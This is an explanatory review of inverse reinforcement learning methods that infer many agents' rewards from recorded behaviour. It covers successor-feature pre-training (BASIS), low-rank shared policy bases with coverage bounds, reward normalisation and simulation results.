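Meta-IRL needs demonstrations of many training tasks. In *Basis for Intentions*, Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) replaced these demonstrations with practice on tasks whose rewards are known, which requires a simulator but no demonstrators. Their method, BASIS, pre-trains a feature function φ, successor features ψ and one weight vector w per task. It fits φ · w to the observed rewards and trains ψ to predict the future totals of φ.

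For a new demonstrator, BASIS keeps φ fixed and starts w at the average of the pre-training weights. It then adjusts w and ψ to predict the demonstrated actions while keeping ψ consistent with φ. If the new goal resembles the old ones, most of the change should be in w.

In one test, an agent first practised picking red, orange or green fruit, one colour per task. The new demonstrator picked 80% red fruit and 20% orange. BASIS needed less than a third as many demonstrations to beat the final results of all three competing methods, both in this test and in two driving simulations. But its value difference in the fruit task was still 15 after 10,000 demonstrations, compared with the expert's total reward of 40. In a highway simulation where the expert preferred the left lane, the BASIS agent kept to that lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the best alternative.

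Successor features and pre-training both helped, but how much each helped depended on the task. Without pre-training, successor features matched or beat the competing methods in the fruit and highway tasks but did poorly in the roundabout task, where pre-training mattered more.

Through pre-training, φ can capture only what the practice rewards depend on. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that someone must design practice tasks relevant to the demonstrator's goal. The fruit task suited this method because the new goal was a mixture of the practised ones.

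Behavioural foundation models, agents trained to handle many possible rewards, use the same linear form but learn the features without rewards. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) notes that a policy selected this way is guaranteed to be optimal if the new reward is a weighted sum of the features. Researchers usually find the weights with a least-squares fit to known reward values, as *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes, but IRL has to find them from behaviour.

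### One table of preferences for all agents

In October 2026, Tran and colleagues applied the idea of shared functions to policies. Their method needs only recorded decisions, each labelled with the agent that made it, and doesn't require reward features or a simulator for the original environment. All N agents act in the same environment, and each is soft-optimal for its own reward.

The method chooses one action a₀ as a reference and describes agent i's policy by its logits:

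Θ_i(s,a) = log π_i(a|s) − log π_i(a₀|s).

A logit of zero means that the agent takes action a as often as the reference action. With one row per agent and one column per state-action pair, the logits form a large table. The low-rank assumption is that every row is a weighted sum of the same k basis functions φ_j:

Θ_i(s,a) = Σ_j W_ij φ_j(s,a).

The weights W_ij are called loadings. The full method has four steps:

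1. Find the loadings and bases that make all the recorded actions most likely, with a penalty on the squared size of both.
2. Recover a reward from each of the k bases.
3. Combine these k rewards using agent i's loadings to get agent i's reward.
4. To predict behaviour in a changed environment, compute each agent's soft-optimal policy there.

Suppose three commuters choose between walking and driving in three parts of a town, with driving as the reference action. Commuter C has never been to the riverside.

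| Commuter | Loadings | Park | High street | Riverside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | Missing |

With two bases, any other row is a weighted sum of A's and B's rows. C's logits at the park and on the high street equal 0.5 × A's logit − B's logit. C's riverside logit must therefore be 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so C should walk there half the time. A separate fit to C's data couldn't predict this, because that data includes no riverside choices.

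If A were the only one who had been to the riverside, C's logit there could take any value, because A's record determines the first basis function at the riverside but gives no information about the second, however many trips it contains. C's own record must also cover enough places to determine both loadings, and one visit to the park would not be enough.

### How much coverage is enough

Tran and colleagues measure this with a coverage constant. Let d_is be the share of the data from agent i in state s, and let Δ be an error in the logits. The constant is

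c₀ = the minimum of Σ d_is ‖Δ_is‖² / ‖Δ‖²,

where Δ_is is the part of the error for agent i in state s. The minimum covers only the errors that their estimation method could plausibly make, given the low-rank structure. If c₀ is zero, some error leaves every observed part of the table unchanged, so the data can't reveal it. If c₀ is positive, the data can reveal every such error, even though parts of the table are missing.

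For n recorded decisions, S states and A actions, the total error in the logits is then, with probability 1 − δ and for large n, at most

(C / c₀) √(k ν log(2(N + SA)/δ) / n).

C depends on the number of actions and the largest possible logit, and ν is larger when one agent or state dominates the data. The loss in a new environment is at most this error times a factor that depends on the dynamics and on which states the policies visit there.

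The bound shows which factors matter but is far too loose for deciding how much data to collect. In the paper's smallest example, two agents choose between two actions in two states, and the second agent never visits the second state. Here c₀ is at least 1/76. With this value and logits between −1 and 1, the formula requires about seven trillion decisions to guarantee a total error below 1 with 95% confidence. In simulations, the error shrank with more data at the predicted rate.

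### From preferences to rewards

A policy leaves one free number per state in the reward, as Cao and colleagues' formula in terms of log-policies shows. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, remove this freedom with an assumption called a normalisation. They choose a reference policy μ and assume that the average reward under μ is a known number g(s) in every state. Their single-agent method, GenPQR, first estimates π and then solves

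Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) Σ μ(b|s′) Q(s′,b),

where the sums are over next states s′ and next actions b. The reward is

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(b|s) Q(s,b) + g(s).

In the original commuter example, the true rewards are 0 for walking, 1 for driving and 4 for the train. If μ gives equal weight to every available action, the average reward is 0.5 at home and 4 at the station. An observer who knows these averages recovers all three rewards exactly. An observer who assumes the averages are zero gets 0.5 for walking, −0.5 for driving and 0 for the train. Both sets of rewards predict the same trips, but the second set would wrongly favour walking if the station closed and the footpath led straight to the office.

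The normalisation has to come from outside knowledge. Economists often assume that doing nothing has a reward of zero. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that a separate set of recorded outcomes, such as patients' results under standard care, could provide the averages.

### A shortcut and its error

The equations for Q and r are linear in log π apart from a constant, so a reward for each basis should be enough to build everyone's reward. The difficulty is that log-policies are not quite weighted sums of the bases. They equal

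log π_i(a|s) = Σ_j W_ij φ_j(s,a) − c_i(s),

where c_i(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Θ_i(s,b)) over actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This term is not linear in the loadings, so handling it exactly can require a separate solution for every agent. Tran and colleagues leave it out, which reduces the number of solutions from N to k.

Apart from potential shaping, the omission has the same effect as giving the agent a bonus of c_i(s) = −log π_i(a₀|s) in each state. The bonus is largest where the agent is least likely to take the reference action. It is harmless if actions don't affect the next state, but otherwise it can distort the reward.

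In the example with reliable trains, the person makes the better choice (travelling from home or staying in the office) 62% of the time. If rewards average zero in each state, the exact method gives the better choice a reward of 0.25 and the other −0.25. The shortcut, with staying as the reference action, gives them 0.125 and −0.125. Under these smaller rewards, the person would make the better choice only 56% of the time.

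Tran and colleagues compared the shortcut with the exact method in 12 tests. Each method did better in five, and two showed no clear difference. But the tests measured correlations between inferred and true rewards, which would not reveal an error that halves every reward. The exact method took between 1.1 and 1.9 times as long with five to eight agents, and the gap grows with the number of agents. The theoretical guarantee applies to the exact method, but the main experiments used the shortcut.

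### Recovering rewards in unvisited states

The experiments used three simulations: a driving task, a grid of four rooms with coloured objects to collect, and a recommender system whose users tire of a topic after enough clicks. In each, the true rewards were weighted sums of four features that the learners could not see, and the method used four basis functions.

One experiment tested whether coverage depends on whose data are available as well as how much. In selected states, Tran and colleagues deleted observations from the agents that contributed most to one direction of variation in the table. In control states, they deleted the same number of observations without this targeting. As they deleted more observations, the error in the targeted direction grew steadily. The extra error relative to the controls was also concentrated in that direction, so having less data can't be the only cause.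 In the commuter example, losing B's visits to the riverside would have a similar effect.

The main comparison had 128 agents with 500 recorded decisions each. The table shows the correlation between inferred and true rewards in states that an agent had never visited but other agents had.

| Method | Driving | Four rooms | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bases | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Separate fits (GenPQR) | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
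| Four clusters | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Shared bases had the largest advantage over separate fits in the recommender system, where users' fatigue keeps them away from many states. The advantage was also large when data were scarce. With 100 decisions per agent in the driving task, the correlation was 0.84 for shared bases and −0.10 for separate fits. With 10,000 decisions per agent, separate fits did almost as well in driving, because each agent had by then visited most kinds of state.

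The cluster method is a version of EM clustering that needs no reward features. It matched shared bases in driving but did much worse in the other two environments, where four distinct rewards could not represent every agent. Adding clusters did not solve the problem. In a smaller test with 10,000 decisions per agent, the best number of clusters gave correlations of 0.77, 0.53 and 0.34, compared with 0.84, 0.72 and 0.72 for shared bases. In driving and the four rooms, the best number was one cluster per agent, which means each reward was learned from a single agent's data.

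Adding agents barely changed the accuracy of shared bases, probably because eight agents were already enough to learn four functions. Sharing did save computing time, which grew as N^0.21 for N agents. Going from 8 to 128 agents took only about 1.8 times as long, compared with roughly 16 times as long for separate fits. With 128 agents, the method was 13 times faster than GenPQR in driving, 6 times faster in the four rooms and 4 times faster in the recommender system.

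A larger group did help with new agents: when Tran and colleagues fixed the bases and fitted only the new agents' loadings, learning the bases from 128 agents instead of 8 raised the correlation by about 0.15. For clusters, the same change lowered the correlation by about 0.25.

### Transfer to a changed recommender

To test the rewards in a new environment, Tran and colleagues made each user's favourite topic appear less often among the recommendations, which pushed users towards states they had rarely visited. Policies computed from the shared-basis rewards earned the highest return at every level of change. For every additional 10% of time spent in unvisited states, the return fell by about 17 percentage points for GenPQR and for IQ-Learn, another single-task method, but showed no clear decline for shared bases.

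This is direct evidence that filling in missing preferences improves decisions, but it comes from only one simulation, the recommender. Tran and colleagues did not run the test in the other two simulations because plausible changes in those did not push agents far enough into unvisited states. The recommender also allowed exact planning with known dynamics, which removes a source of error that real applications would have.

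### What the shared functions assume

The low-rank assumption concerns policies and does not follow from simple rewards. Suppose a café sells coffee and tea, and a visitor chooses one. The soft value of going in is log(exp(coffee) + exp(tea)). Someone who values coffee at 2 and tea at 0 values the café at 2.13, as does someone with the opposite tastes. A visitor who values both at 2 has rewards equal to the sum of theirs, but values the café at 2.69, well below the 4.25 that their café values add up to. Policies may therefore need more bases than rewards do.

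Guo and Moothedath (2026), in *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, make the assumption about the rewards instead, but their learner can explore and observe rewards directly. When researchers have only behaviour to learn from, an assumption about policies is easier to check, because they can test whether adding bases improves predictions of held-out choices. In Tran and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell gradually with too few bases, and using too many did little harm. Accuracy stopped improving at four bases in the recommender system but kept rising beyond four in the other two tests.

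Because all the agents act in one environment, their combined records still leave the free numbers in each reward undetermined. The method uses the normalisation to set these numbers and requires it to hold for every agent. Tran and colleagues converted the true rewards to this normalisation before computing the correlations, so high correlations don't show that the assumption would be right for real commuters or viewers. The method has been tested only on simulated data.
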